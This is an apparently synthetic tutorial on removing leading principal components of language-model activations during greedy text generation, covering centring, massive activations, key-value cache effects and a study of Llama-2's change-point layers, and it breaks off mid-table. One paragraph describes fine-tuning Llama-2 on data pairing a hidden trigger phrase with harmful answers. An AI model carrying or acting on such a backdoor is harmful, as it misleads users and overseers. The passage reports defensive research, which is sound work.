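# Removing the leading principal components of a language model's activations during text generation

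## Activations, principal components and deterministic generation

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The leading principal components of a set of activations are the few directions along which they vary most. In this experiment, researchers find these directions using activations collected from one layer, remove them while the model generates text, and compare the result with the intact model's output for the same prompt. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on a chat version of Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*.

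Deleting a direction from a model's activations in the middle of a long computation can change the generated text for reasons that have little to do with meaning. The direction may sometimes have encoded whatever went missing from the text, but "encoded" can mean several things. Judging whether it did takes some knowledge of what an activation is and how the model turns it into text.

### From tokens to the next token

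The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. At this stage the vector reflects the token itself and, in some designs, its position. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare it to a definition without context, which is enough to guess that "pie" might follow "apple" but not much more.

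The model's layers then revise the vector one after another. The Llama-type model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and uses a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token position, so a text of a thousand tokens produces about 131 million numbers, counting only each layer's output. Researchers call the vector at one position and one layer an activation, or a hidden state.

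Each layer has two parts, an attention part and a feed-forward network. Neither overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there, so that at layer 12, for one position,

h₁₂ = h₁₁ + a₁₂ + m₁₂

where h₁₁ is the vector that arrives from layer 11, a₁₂ is the update from attention and m₁₂ the update from the feed-forward network. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

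The additive structure is also why researchers talk about directions rather than individual numbers in the list. A direction is a weighted mix of all 4,096 coordinates, and an activation's coordinate along it is a single number that measures how far the vector points that way. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that connect it to the layers, without changing the model's behaviour, so no single coordinate has special standing in this idealised picture. Real models depart from it somewhat, because a few coordinates can take on enormous values at particular tokens. These values are called massive activations, and they may dominate the leading component. Many researchers go further and adopt the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a property of the text, such as furriness in Beckmann and Queloz's example, corresponds to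 a direction, and that the coordinate along it tracks how strongly the model represents that property.

The feed-forward network works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. For each token, attention computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then adds information from those positions to the token's vector in proportion to the weights. The vector for "bank" can therefore pick up information from "water" and "mud" earlier in the sentence and shift towards the riverside meaning. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the residual stream as running vertically, through the layers, and attention as running horizontally, across the positions of the text.

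Attention in these models reaches only backwards. The last position is therefore the only one with access to the entire text so far, and its vector determines what comes next. After the final layer the model rescales that vector (a step called normalisation) and multiplies it by a large matrix, the unembedding matrix, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole readout in a line:

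p(next token) = softmax(W · LN(h_last))

with W for the unembedding matrix, LN for the normalisation and h_last for the final vector at the last position. The model picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure.

A deletion at layer 12 can therefore affect the output in several ways. It changes the input to layers 13 to 32 at the same position, and it changes what later positions receive from that position through attention. Once it causes the model to pick a different token, every later step also starts from a different text.

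### A long, thin cloud of points

Suppose we record the activation at one layer for the last token of each of several hundred prompts. Each activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and together the points form a cloud whose centre is the average activation. Three dimensions are enough to show the idea. In three dimensions, the cloud could be shaped like a cigar, long in one direction and thin in the other two.

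Variance measures how spread out the points are along a straight line through their centre. It is the average squared distance from the centre after each point is projected perpendicularly onto the line. The first principal component, PC1, is the line with the largest variance, which for a cigar-shaped cloud is the long axis. PC2 is the line with the largest variance among those at right angles to PC1. Each later component is chosen the same way, at right angles to all the earlier ones, down to the direction with the least variance. The method requires these right angles, whether or not the properties that a model represents lie at right angles to one another.

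Principal component analysis can find a direction of high variance even when the variance is the same along every coordinate. For example, the four points (2, 2), (−2, −2), (½, −½) and (−½, ½) have their centre at (0, 0) and a variance of 2.125 along each coordinate. Along the diagonal through (2, 2), however, the variance is 4, and along the opposite diagonal it is 0.25. The first diagonal is PC1, and it carries 94% of the total variance. Deleting PC1 moves the first two points to the centre and leaves the other two unchanged. If the centre were elsewhere, the deletion would still remove only each point's deviation from the centre along that diagonal.

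In practice a researcher gets the components from a singular value decomposition, or SVD. Arrange the activations in a table X, one row per prompt and one column per coordinate, with the average already subtracted. The decomposition splits the table into three factors:

X = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V, the right singular vectors, are the principal components. Σ holds the singular values, one for each component, from largest to smallest. In the toy case, they are 4 and 1. Squaring a singular value and dividing by the number of prompts gives the variance along its component. The product UΣ gives each prompt's coordinate along each component.

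Real activations vary more along some directions than others. Elhage and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the vectors that large models assign to tokens at the input and output, and found that the leading components, a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions, held most of the variance. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the use of principal components on neural networks back to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman used them to follow the internal state of a small recurrent network (a design that processes words in order and carries a state forward) as it worked through a sentence.

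Principal component analysis uses only the activations, without labels or the model's output, so it doesn't take into account what the text means. It finds the directions in which the activations vary most in one sample, at one layer and one choice of token position. A direction that separates recipes from tax forms may rank near the top in a sample that mixes the two, but far down in a sample of recipes alone.

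### Deleting and reading out

Elman's use of principal components was observational. Deletion turns them into a tool of intervention, which researchers call ablation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, define it as setting some internal quantity to zero or to an average value, letting the rest of the computation proceed, and measuring the change in an output of interest:

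change = output with the edit − output without it

The quantity can be a single number, a whole component of the model or, as here, an activation's coordinate along a direction. Ablation is a test of necessity. If a behaviour deteriorates when the researcher removes some part of the model, then in those conditions the behaviour depended on that part. (In a related method, patching, the replacement value comes from a run on a different input.)

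A probe, by contrast, is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, that a researcher trains to recover a property from activations. To train a probe for grammatical number, for example, the researcher collects activations from sentences with singular and plural subjects, labels them, and adjusts the weights until the sum separates the two groups. The researcher then checks the probe's accuracy on new sentences. High accuracy means that the property can be decoded from the activation. Probing doesn't change the model's computation or the text it generates.

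Unlike probing, ablation needs no labels and affects the model's output. Zhang and colleagues consider probing weak evidence about causes and interventions such as ablation strong evidence, though they add that interventions may introduce artefacts.

The method in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) starts from a named property, such as part of speech, removes the information that lets a classifier recover it, and checks whether the model gets worse at predicting words. Removing principal components reverses this order. Researchers choose a direction for its variance, delete it, and then read the altered text to name the property that changed. They don't need a prior hypothesis about grammar, format or reasoning, which makes the method good for exploration, but much depends on the judgment of the person naming the change.

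### Generation without chance

A chatbot usually picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers. In an ablation experiment, a difference between the intact and edited runs could therefore be due to chance. To isolate the effect of the edit, a researcher would have to generate many answers with and without it and compare the two sets.

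Greedy decoding does away with the lottery. The lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, define it by the rule

yₜ = the token w with the highest p(w | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens generated so far. At each step the model simply takes the top-scoring token. The result need not be the most probable text overall. Finding that one would mean searching through every possible continuation, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁰ continuations of just twenty tokens. But greedy decoding is cheap, and it gives one answer per prompt. The researcher can lay the intact model's text beside the edited model's text, prompt by prompt, and ask where they part. Liu and colleagues switched sampling off in order to minimise randomness.

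In practice, greedy decoding can occasionally produce different text from the same prompt. Computers round as they add, so the order in which they add many numbers can change the last digits of the sum, and that order depends partly on how many prompts the software processes together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this rounding can change which token is chosen when two tokens have almost equal scores. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small demonstration that ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B alone and then in four kinds of batch. Three of the batches gave the same text as the solo run, but in a batch of eight identical prompts the output diverged at token 58.

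The precision of the arithmetic matters much more. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran models in two common 16-bit number formats on identical hardware and found that between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different text, depending on the model and the benchmark. Often a single changed token altered the rest of the answer. Higher precision makes the output more consistent. In one test on mathematics problems in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), over 90% of a model's answers differed between computing configurations in a 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit format.

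To limit variation unrelated to the removal, the intact and edited runs should use the same hardware, number format and batch size. Repeating the intact run shows how much the text still varies when no components are removed.

### Varying with, containing and using

When deleting a direction changes the generated text, saying that the direction "encodes" what changed can mean at least three different things. Grammatical number is a convenient example for telling them apart, taking the deleted direction to be a principal component of layer 12.

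One claim is that the direction *varies with* grammatical number, meaning that activations from sentences with plural subjects lie further along it, on average, than activations from sentences with singular subjects. The decomposition alone doesn't show this, because a large variance shows only that activations spread out along the direction, not what the spread is related to. A difference in averages could also arise indirectly, for example if the plural sentences in the sample happened to be longer.

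A second claim is that the direction *contains* the information, meaning that someone who knew only a new sentence's coordinate along the direction could work out whether its subject was singular or plural. Different averages do not guarantee this, since the two groups may still overlap almost completely. Different averages are not necessary either. If singular sentences sat near the centre and plural ones at both ends, the averages could be the same, but the coordinate would still distinguish the two groups.

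The third claim is that the model *uses* the direction, meaning that later layers depend on the coordinate when they choose between "is" and "are". *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) examines this by finding an encoding of number with a probe and counting it as functional only if erasing it harms the model's performance on verb agreement. Information can be present without being functional. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that probes have recovered a good deal of information from the residual stream that the next-token predictions do not reveal, including the correct answer in cases where the model's output was wrong.

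Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that gathered evidence for these claims in separate steps. Researchers first found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet whose coordinate rose when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and even in pictures, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. This established a strong correlation. They then fixed the coordinate at ten times its normal maximum, and the model, when asked about its physical form, replied that it was the bridge. This result shows that later layers respond to the direction when its coordinate is far above its usual range. Deleting a direction instead tests whether the model's ordinary text depends on it at ordinary strength.

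## How to compute the components and remove them

Removing the leading components takes two runs of the model. The researcher collects activations in the first run, then edits the activations at the chosen layer in the second and lets the remaining layers run on the result.

### The removal formula

For layer 12, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the intact model on the sample texts and record N activations at the output of layer 12. Each activation h is a vector of d numbers.
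2. Compute their average, m, and subtract it from every activation. The results form a table X with N rows and d columns.
3. Compute the decomposition X = U Σ Vᵀ and keep the first K columns of V. They form a matrix V_K with d rows and K columns.
4. Run the model on the test prompts. At the output of layer 12, replace h with h′ and pass h′ to layer 13:

h′ = h − V_K V_Kᵀ (h − m)

In the formula, h − m is the activation's deviation from the average. Multiplying this deviation by V_Kᵀ gives its coordinates along the K components. Multiplying those coordinates by V_K gives a vector of length d, which the formula subtracts from h.

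To find out what value the removed coordinates end up with, multiply h′ by V_Kᵀ. The columns of V_K have length one and lie at right angles to each other, so V_Kᵀ V_K is the identity matrix, and

V_Kᵀ h′ = V_Kᵀ h − V_Kᵀ (h − m) = V_Kᵀ m

For every prompt, the edited activation h′ has the same coordinates along the K removed components as the sample mean m, so the formula performs mean replacement. Setting these coordinates to zero would require h − V_K V_Kᵀ h instead, which differs from h′ by the constant vector V_K V_Kᵀ m. Applying the removal twice has the same effect as applying it once, because the first application leaves no deviation from the mean along these components.

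Equations 6 and 7 in Liu and colleagues are equivalent to the formula above. The K leading terms of the decomposition, U_K Σ_K V_Kᵀ, are the part of the centred table that lies along the K components. Since X V_K = U_K Σ_K, this part equals X V_K V_Kᵀ, and its row for an activation h is V_K V_Kᵀ (h − m). Subtracting this part from the original activations gives the formula, as does deleting the leading terms from the centred table and adding the mean back. The Llama-2 experiment therefore set the removed coordinates to their values in the sample mean, not to zero.

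### What goes wrong without centring

For example, the two-dimensional activations (10, 5), (10, −3), (11, 1) and (9, 1) have mean (10, 1). Subtracting the mean gives (0, 4), (0, −4), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so PC1 is the vertical direction (0, 1), which accounts for 94% of the variance. Removing PC1 from the first centred activation, (0, 4), leaves (0, 0), and adding the mean back gives (10, 1).

If the researcher forgets to subtract the mean, the decomposition looks for the direction along which the points lie furthest from the origin, and all four points lie far out to the right. The top direction is then about (0.994, 0.107), less than half a degree away from the direction of the mean itself. Removing it without reference to the mean gives very different results:

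| Original point | After centred removal | After uncentred removal |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 5) | (10, 1) | (−0.42, 3.87) |
| (10, −3) | (10, 1) | (0.44, −4.03) |
| (11, 1) | (11, 1) | (0.02, −0.19) |
| (9, 1) | (9, 1) | (0.00, 0.03) |

Without centring, the removal deletes most of what the points have in common and keeps most of their differences. The first two points were 8 units apart and are still 7.95 apart. The mistake is hard to spot in the decomposition's output, because the top direction accounts for 93% of the total squared length, close to the correct 94% of the variance.

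Removal also changes the vector's length. Uncentred removal shortens (10, 5) from 11.2 to 3.9, while centred removal shortens it only to 10.05. In most language models, each part of the next layer first rescales its input to a standard size. After uncentred removal, this rescaling would enlarge what is left of the vector by a factor of almost three, amplifying every direction that the researcher meant to leave alone.

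The mean is substantial in real models. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) reports that in Phi-2, a 32-layer open model, the mean vector was 33% to 44% as long as a typical activation over most of the model's depth. Tuomi then removed each activation's projection onto the mean direction at a single layer. The damage, measured as KL divergence (how far one probability distribution departs from another, with zero for identical ones), was 1.43 at layer 6, 0.52 at layer 10 and 0.27 at layer 14. Removing an equally large vector along a random direction produced a divergence of only 0.020 to 0.025. If the activations are not centred and the top component lies close to the mean, removing that component would cause large changes of this kind, which a researcher might mistake for evidence about what distinguishes one prompt from another.

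The procedure uses centring both to compute the directions and to remove them, but an implementation can centre in one step and not the other. If PC1 is computed correctly but the coordinate along it is replaced by zero instead of its mean, the point (10, 5) goes to (10, 0). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of directions that separate languages, uses a zeroing formula, h′ = h − λUUᵀh, where U holds the directions and λ sets the strength. The coordinates along these directions become zero at λ = 1, while any smaller value only shrinks them, and dividing by 1 − λ would restore them exactly.

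### When the components are not unique

If the last two points move outwards to (14, 1) and (6, 1), the mean is still (10, 1), but the cloud now extends equally far horizontally and vertically. Both singular values are √32, about 5.7, and the variance is the same along every line through the centre, so PC1 is no longer unique. The software still returns a direction, but which one depends on rounding and the details of the algorithm. If it returns (0, 1), removing that component moves (10, 5) to (10, 1). If it returns (1, 0), the point stays where it is, and if it returns the diagonal between them, the point moves to (8, 3).

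Exact ties are unlikely in real activations, but near ties are also a problem because a small change in one activation can turn PC1 by a right angle. For example, raising the first point from (10, 5) to (10, 5.2) makes PC1 vertical, while moving the third point from (14, 1) to (14.2, 1) instead makes it horizontal.

When two components have nearly equal singular values, their individual directions are partly arbitrary. Removing both avoids the problem, because V_K V_Kᵀ depends only on the space that the removed components span together. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether the software returns a component or its negative. A sensible K therefore falls just before a clear drop in the singular values. If the fifth and sixth are nearly equal, for example, removing five components is partly arbitrary, whereas removing six may be stable. It also makes little sense to interpret PC3 on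 its own if PC3 and PC4 have nearly equal singular values.

One way to check whether the components are stable is to split the sample texts at random, compute the components separately for each half, and compare them. If V_A and V_B are the matrices of components from the two halves, the sum of the squared entries of V_Aᵀ V_B, divided by K, is 1 if the halves give the same space and about K/d if the spaces are unrelated.

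### Which tokens enter the sample

A sample can include activations from every token of each text or only from selected positions, such as the last token of each prompt. The first token needs particular care because it produces massive activations in nearly all the models examined in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), largely regardless of which token it is. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them.

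Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much these few tokens matter. They computed PC1's share of the variance for several models on texts of up to 128 tokens, first with all tokens, then without the first position, and then also without special tokens such as the marker for the start of a text:

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
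|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

In GPT-2, first tokens made up at most 1.3% of the sample, yet leaving them out reduced PC1's share from 97% to 4%. PC1 in the full sample was essentially the difference between first tokens and all others. Leaving out first tokens made little difference in Qwen-2.5-7B and Pythia-1.4B, so this method does not work for every model.

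Another approach is to drop activations by size, using a cutoff that suits the layer. In a test on Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan discarded activations whose norm exceeded a set multiple of the median. At layer 7, cutoffs of five, ten and twenty times the median all removed 0.8% of the activations and cut PC1's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. At layer 30, a cutoff of ten times the median reduced the share from 75% to 8%, but a cutoff of twenty times removed nothing.

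Text length also affects the components, since a sample of short texts has more first positions. At one layer of Pythia-160M, PC1 accounted for 88% of the variance when Delisle and Tan cut the text into pieces of 128 tokens, 67% with pieces of 512, and 33% when they joined texts into contexts of 2,049.

Extreme values distort the mean as well as the components. Suppose each sequence has 100 tokens, and the coordinate along PC1 is 1,000 for the first token and 0 for the rest. The mean coordinate is then 10, so mean replacement would give every token a value that none of them had before. Tuomi avoided this by leaving the first sixteen positions out of both the averages and the edits.

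Sampling only the last prompt token also avoids the first position, except in single-token prompts. In a chat model, that token is usually part of the template that opens the assistant's turn, so it is the same for every prompt. The variance then comes from the preceding context, which suits an experiment about differences between prompts. But the mean of these activations may be a poor average for the tokens of an answer. Applying the same m and V_K to generated tokens pulls their coordinates towards a value typical of a template token. For an edit at every generated token, the sample should include activations from generated answers.

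### How many activations, and from which texts

After centring, N activations span at most N − 1 directions. With ten prompts and K = 9, removing the components would therefore replace all ten activations with their mean. This would erase every difference between the prompts at that position, so an experimenter would learn nothing about the nine components in particular.

Even a sample of several hundred activations can produce a false leading component. If activations varied equally in all 4,096 directions, no component would be real, but some direction in a random sample would still have the largest variance. A standard result on random matrices gives that variance as about (1 + √(d/N))² times the true value, where d is the number of dimensions and N is the number of sampled activations. This is nearly 18 times for N = 400 and 1.3 times for N = 200,000. On new texts, the apparent leading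 component from the small sample would have no more variance than any other direction.

The number of activations needed depends on how much the component stands out from the others. A few hundred may be enough for a PC1 that accounts for 97% of the variance, but not for a PC8 that accounts for 1%. Delisle and Tan used 50,000 activations to compute the mean and the components in one set of experiments, and 200,000 to compute the mean and PC1 in another. Tokens from the same text resemble each other, however, so 50,000 tokens from fifty documents contain less information than 50,000 from several thousand.

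It helps to estimate the components on some texts and test the removal on others. If the effect disappears on the new texts, the components may have reflected peculiarities of the original sample. *Beyond Accuracy* estimated its directions on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, and applied the removal to MGSM, a different collection in several languages.

The new texts still have to resemble the sample enough for its mean to apply. Tuomi compared the mean directions for different kinds of input using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The mean for one set of prose had a cosine of 0.97 to 0.98 with the mean for other prose, 0.76 to 0.84 with the mean for code, and below 0.06 with the mean for a single repeated token. A removal based on prose would therefore move code activations towards the prose average, and that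 shift could cause some of the change in the output.

### Which layer, and how many

The components of one layer don't carry over automatically to another. In Phi-2, Tuomi found that the mean directions of neighbouring layers had a cosine of 0.99, but those of layers 6 and 30 had a cosine of just 0.24. The share of the variance along PC1 changes with depth as well: in Qwen3-8B-Base, with all tokens in the sample, it fell from 99.7% at layer 7 to 75% at layer 30. Each layer needs its own m and V_K, and the edit has to act at exactly the point from which the sample came. (Layer numbers are a common source of error, because some software counts the initial token vectors as layer zero.)

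Removing a component in an early layer can affect many later layers, but those layers can also restore the missing information. An edit near the output leaves fewer layers for either to happen. If the text stays the same after an early edit, the component may have been irrelevant, or later layers may have restored the information it carried.

Tuomi found that when the mean direction of Phi-2's activations was removed at one layer, it built up again over the following layers, because every layer's attention part and feed-forward network added a small amount along roughly the same direction. Removing it at later layers too prevented the recovery but was nearly catastrophic for the model's predictions. The experiment removed the mean direction, whereas a centred removal leaves the mean in place, but a principal component can recover in the same way if several layers write to it.

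Removing the components at every layer blocks this kind of recovery, but the result is harder to interpret. Editing the output of layer 12 changes the activations at layer 13, so they no longer match the unedited run used to compute layer 13's mean and components. This mismatch may grow with each further layer. Heavy damage then suggests that the model needed something along these directions at some layer, but doesn't show which one. Removing the components at one layer per run, and repeating this for several layers, locates the effect better, though it can miss information that later layers supply again.

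### How the edit persists through the key-value cache

So far the edit has concerned one vector at one position. During generation, later tokens also draw on earlier positions through attention. For each position, a layer computes a key and a value by multiplying the activation h (after normalisation) by fixed matrices:

k = W_K h and v = W_V h

The model compares the current token's query with each position's key to set the attention weight on that position's value. Because tokens can't attend to later positions, the keys and values of earlier positions stay the same as the text grows, so software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes an initial prefill phase, in which the model processes the whole prompt and fills the cache. After that, the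 model processes one new token at a time.

Suppose a researcher edits the output of layer 12 at the last prompt token during prefill. Layers 13 to 32 then compute their keys and values for that position from the edited vector, and the cache keeps them for the rest of the answer. The keys and values of layers 1 to 12 at that position don't change, because the model computed them before the edit. Earlier prompt positions don't change in any layer.

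The missing information can therefore return. For example, if the deleted component recorded whether the question was in French, the activations of the question's tokens, which precede the edited token, may carry the same information. Attention at layer 13 can then copy it back into the residual stream at the last position. How early such information reaches other positions varies. *All for One* (2025) notes that attention can gather information from earlier tokens from the first layer on, though the early layers may do little of this in practice.

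For some tasks, it is easier to tell by which layer attention has moved the needed information to the last position. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) studied additions of three-digit numbers and switched off the output of attention from a chosen layer through the last. Accuracy collapsed when the starting layer was 16 or earlier but was essentially unchanged when it was 17 or later, so the last position evidently held everything the intact model needed by layer 17. A deletion at layer 20 therefore tests that position more cleanly than one at layer 10, although attention in the edited model might still bring in information from earlier positions that the intact model didn't need.

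### Editing once or at every generated token

If the researcher edits only the last prompt token's activation at layer 12, the edit directly affects the choice of the first generated token. The model then processes the generated tokens without editing their activations, so the edit affects the rest of the answer only through the last prompt token's cached keys and values and through the text already generated. If the researcher also edits every generated token, each new position contributes edited keys and values to layers 13 to 32, while the earlier prompt positions keep their original ones.

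| Positions edited at layer 12 | Positions that keep the original coordinates there |
|---|---|
| Last prompt token | Earlier prompt tokens and all generated tokens |
| Last prompt token and every generated token | Earlier prompt tokens |
| All prompt tokens and every generated token | None |

Even editing every position does not guarantee that the information is gone, because other directions may carry a copy of it.

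An edit at a few positions can still affect predictions many tokens later. Tuomi removed the mean direction at eight consecutive positions of layer 6 in Phi-2 and measured the effect at later, unedited positions. At a distance of 32 tokens, the predictions still differed from the intact model's, with a KL divergence about 16% as large as at the edited positions. Under greedy decoding, half the continuations departed from the original within two steps.

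Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compared editing a few tokens with editing throughout generation, in four models and on five tasks. They pushed activations towards a chosen behaviour, such as politeness, by adding a direction to them or rotating them towards it. Editing one or five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt, often kept much of the effect of editing throughout and did less harm to the model's general abilities. In one task, an edit at the start changed the format of the final answer, which came after the model had written out its reasoning.

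Deletion may well fade sooner than this. Steering puts a signal into one position, and later tokens can fetch it from there, whereas deletion leaves intact copies at other positions. Zhu and Zhu also show that, for an added direction, one strong edit can approximate several weak ones. The required strength is

β = λ × (attention weight on all the edited positions) ÷ (attention weight on the single position)

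where λ is the strength of the weak edits. If a later token puts 40% of its attention on twenty steered positions and 2% on one of them, that one needs twenty times the strength. A deletion can't make up for fewer positions in this way, since a coordinate's deviation can't go below zero without reversing its sign.

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) point out in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that small changes can compound when activations are edited continuously, because each edit also affects higher layers and later tokens. They instead change the cached keys and values once, after prefill, and generate without further edits. Removing components is less prone to runaway growth than repeated addition, because it can't take away more deviation than the activation has. However, the disturbance to other directions can still build up from token to token.

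The timing of a single edit also matters. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) amplified features related to reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it solved school mathematics problems. Without the edit, the most probable first tokens were mostly numbers and symbols, as if the model were about to answer immediately. Editing at the first step moved it towards writing out its reasoning. Delaying the edit beyond the first step sharply reduced this effect when only the strongest feature was amplified, but weakened it gradually when the ten strongest were.

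The first token has such influence partly because the model builds on its own output. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) also describes this feedback loop in models with some of their weights deleted. After a single edit, a later difference may therefore come from the altered cache or from the altered wording. Zhu and Zhu say their behavioural experiments don't distinguish between the two. One way to separate them is to give both models the same fixed text, a method known as teacher forcing.

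Another option is to keep edits out of the key-value cache. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) does this when adding directions to Gemma-2-2B, so each new token depends only on the visible text and the current direction. A removal experiment would edit the activations at the current position to choose the next token, but store that position's keys and values from an unedited run.

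A researcher can end up with this design by accident, because the effect of an instruction to edit the last position at every step depends on whether the cache is on. With the cache on, earlier positions stay edited, so the number of edited positions grows with each step. With the cache off, the software recomputes the whole text at each step and edits only the newest position, so the earlier ones return to their original state.

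### Pseudocode

The following sketch keeps the cache on. Setting `edit_every_token` to false restricts the edit to the last prompt token.

```
# Estimate the components on the sample texts
H = activations at output of layer L      # N × d, in 32-bit
m = mean of the rows of H
U, S, Vt = svd(H - m)
V = transpose(first K rows of Vt)         # d × K

def remove(h):
    return h - V @ (transpose(V) @ (h - m))

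# Generate greedily on the test prompts
tokens, cache, prefill = prompt, empty, true
while answer is unfinished:
    h, cache = run layers 1 to L on tokens, using cache
    if prefill or edit_every_token:
        h[last] = remove(h[last])
    h, cache = run layers L+1 to final on h, using cache
    next_token = argmax(logits(h[last]))
    append next_token to answer
    tokens, prefill = [next_token], false
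```

The edit comes before layer L+1, so the later layers store keys and values computed from the edited vector. Applying `remove` to every row of h during prefill edits the whole prompt as well. For a large sample, it takes less computation to form the d × d matrix (H − m)ᵀ(H − m) and take its leading eigenvectors, which are the same components. Either way, the arithmetic needs 32-bit precision, because in float16 the square of any number above 256 is too large to represent.

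Some simple tests catch most programming errors. With the subtraction switched off but the rest of the editing code in place, the model should generate the same tokens as the intact model. Tuomi ran a similar check by scaling the mean direction by one, which left the predictions unchanged. With the subtraction on, Vᵀ(h′ − m) should be zero apart from rounding. If the software processes prompts of different lengths together, it should add the padding on the left. Otherwise the last position of a short prompt is a padding token, and the edit misses the real last token.

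## What changed in Llama-2 when its leading components were removed

Liu and colleagues wanted to predict which layers of a model would change most during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a new task. They found that these were the layers whose activations differ most from those of neighbouring layers, a difference that can be measured before fine-tuning. They call these change-point layers. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they found them at layers 8 to 14, regardless of which dataset the prompts came from. They then removed components at layer 12 to see what the leading ones encoded.

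A separate experiment gives some support for the choice of layers. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on data that paired a hidden trigger phrase with harmful answers, after which GPT-4 gave the worst harmfulness score to 35% of the model's answers. Freezing the five layers that differed least from their neighbours during fine-tuning lowered the figure to 17.7%, and freezing the five that differed most lowered it to 9%. So the measure picks out layers that matter for fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that the leading components of those layers have a meaning a reader could name.

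### How the layer was chosen

The measure of similarity between layers is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks. Run the same prompts through the model, record the activations at two layers, and centre them to get two tables, X and Y, with one row per prompt. Then

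CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The formula compares how the two layers arrange the prompts. If the same pairs of prompts lie close together in both layers, and the same pairs lie far apart, CKA is near 1. If the two arrangements have nothing in common, it is 0. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) points out that rotating the activations, or rescaling them all by the same factor, leaves CKA unchanged, while stretching some directions more than others can change it.

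Liu and colleagues averaged each layer's CKA with the layers around it. A relatively low average marks a change-point layer. In their plot for Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, an instruction dataset, the scale for these averages runs only from 0.95 to 1, so even at the change points, the model arranges the prompts much as it does in the neighbouring layers.

To see which components cause the drop, it helps to rewrite CKA in terms of them. Let λᵢ be the squared singular values of X, also called eigenvalues, and let uᵢ be the columns of U, which list how the prompts are placed along each component. Let μⱼ and wⱼ be the same quantities for Y. Then

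CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · wⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² × Σⱼ μⱼ²)

A component's influence on CKA grows with the square of its eigenvalue, so small components have little effect. Suppose both layers have two components with eigenvalues 16 and 1. If the prompts' positions along each component are the same in both layers, CKA is 257/257 = 1. Replacing PC2 in the second layer with an unrelated component of the same size lowers CKA to 256/257, or 0.996. Replacing PC1 instead lowers it to 1/257, or 0.004.

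Liu and colleagues tracked the components themselves with canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA takes the prompts' coordinates along the top K components at two layers and finds a weighted mix of each layer's coordinates so that the two mixes correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until it has K pairs. The average of the K correlations is 1 if the two layers place the prompts in the same K-dimensional space. If PC2 and PC3 swapped places between two layers, for example, the average would stay at 1 for K = 3 but fall to 0.5 for K = 2.

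CCA would not give useful results on whole activations here, because they have 4,096 coordinates and there are only a few hundred prompts. Kornblith and colleagues showed that CCA, like any measure unaffected by invertible linear changes, can't give meaningful similarities when there are more dimensions than data points. In this case, it could nearly always find perfect correlations. Using only the top few components avoids the problem.

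Across layers, the CCA average for the top three components rose and fell with CKA. Liu and colleagues measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the layers in the same order:

| Prompts | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
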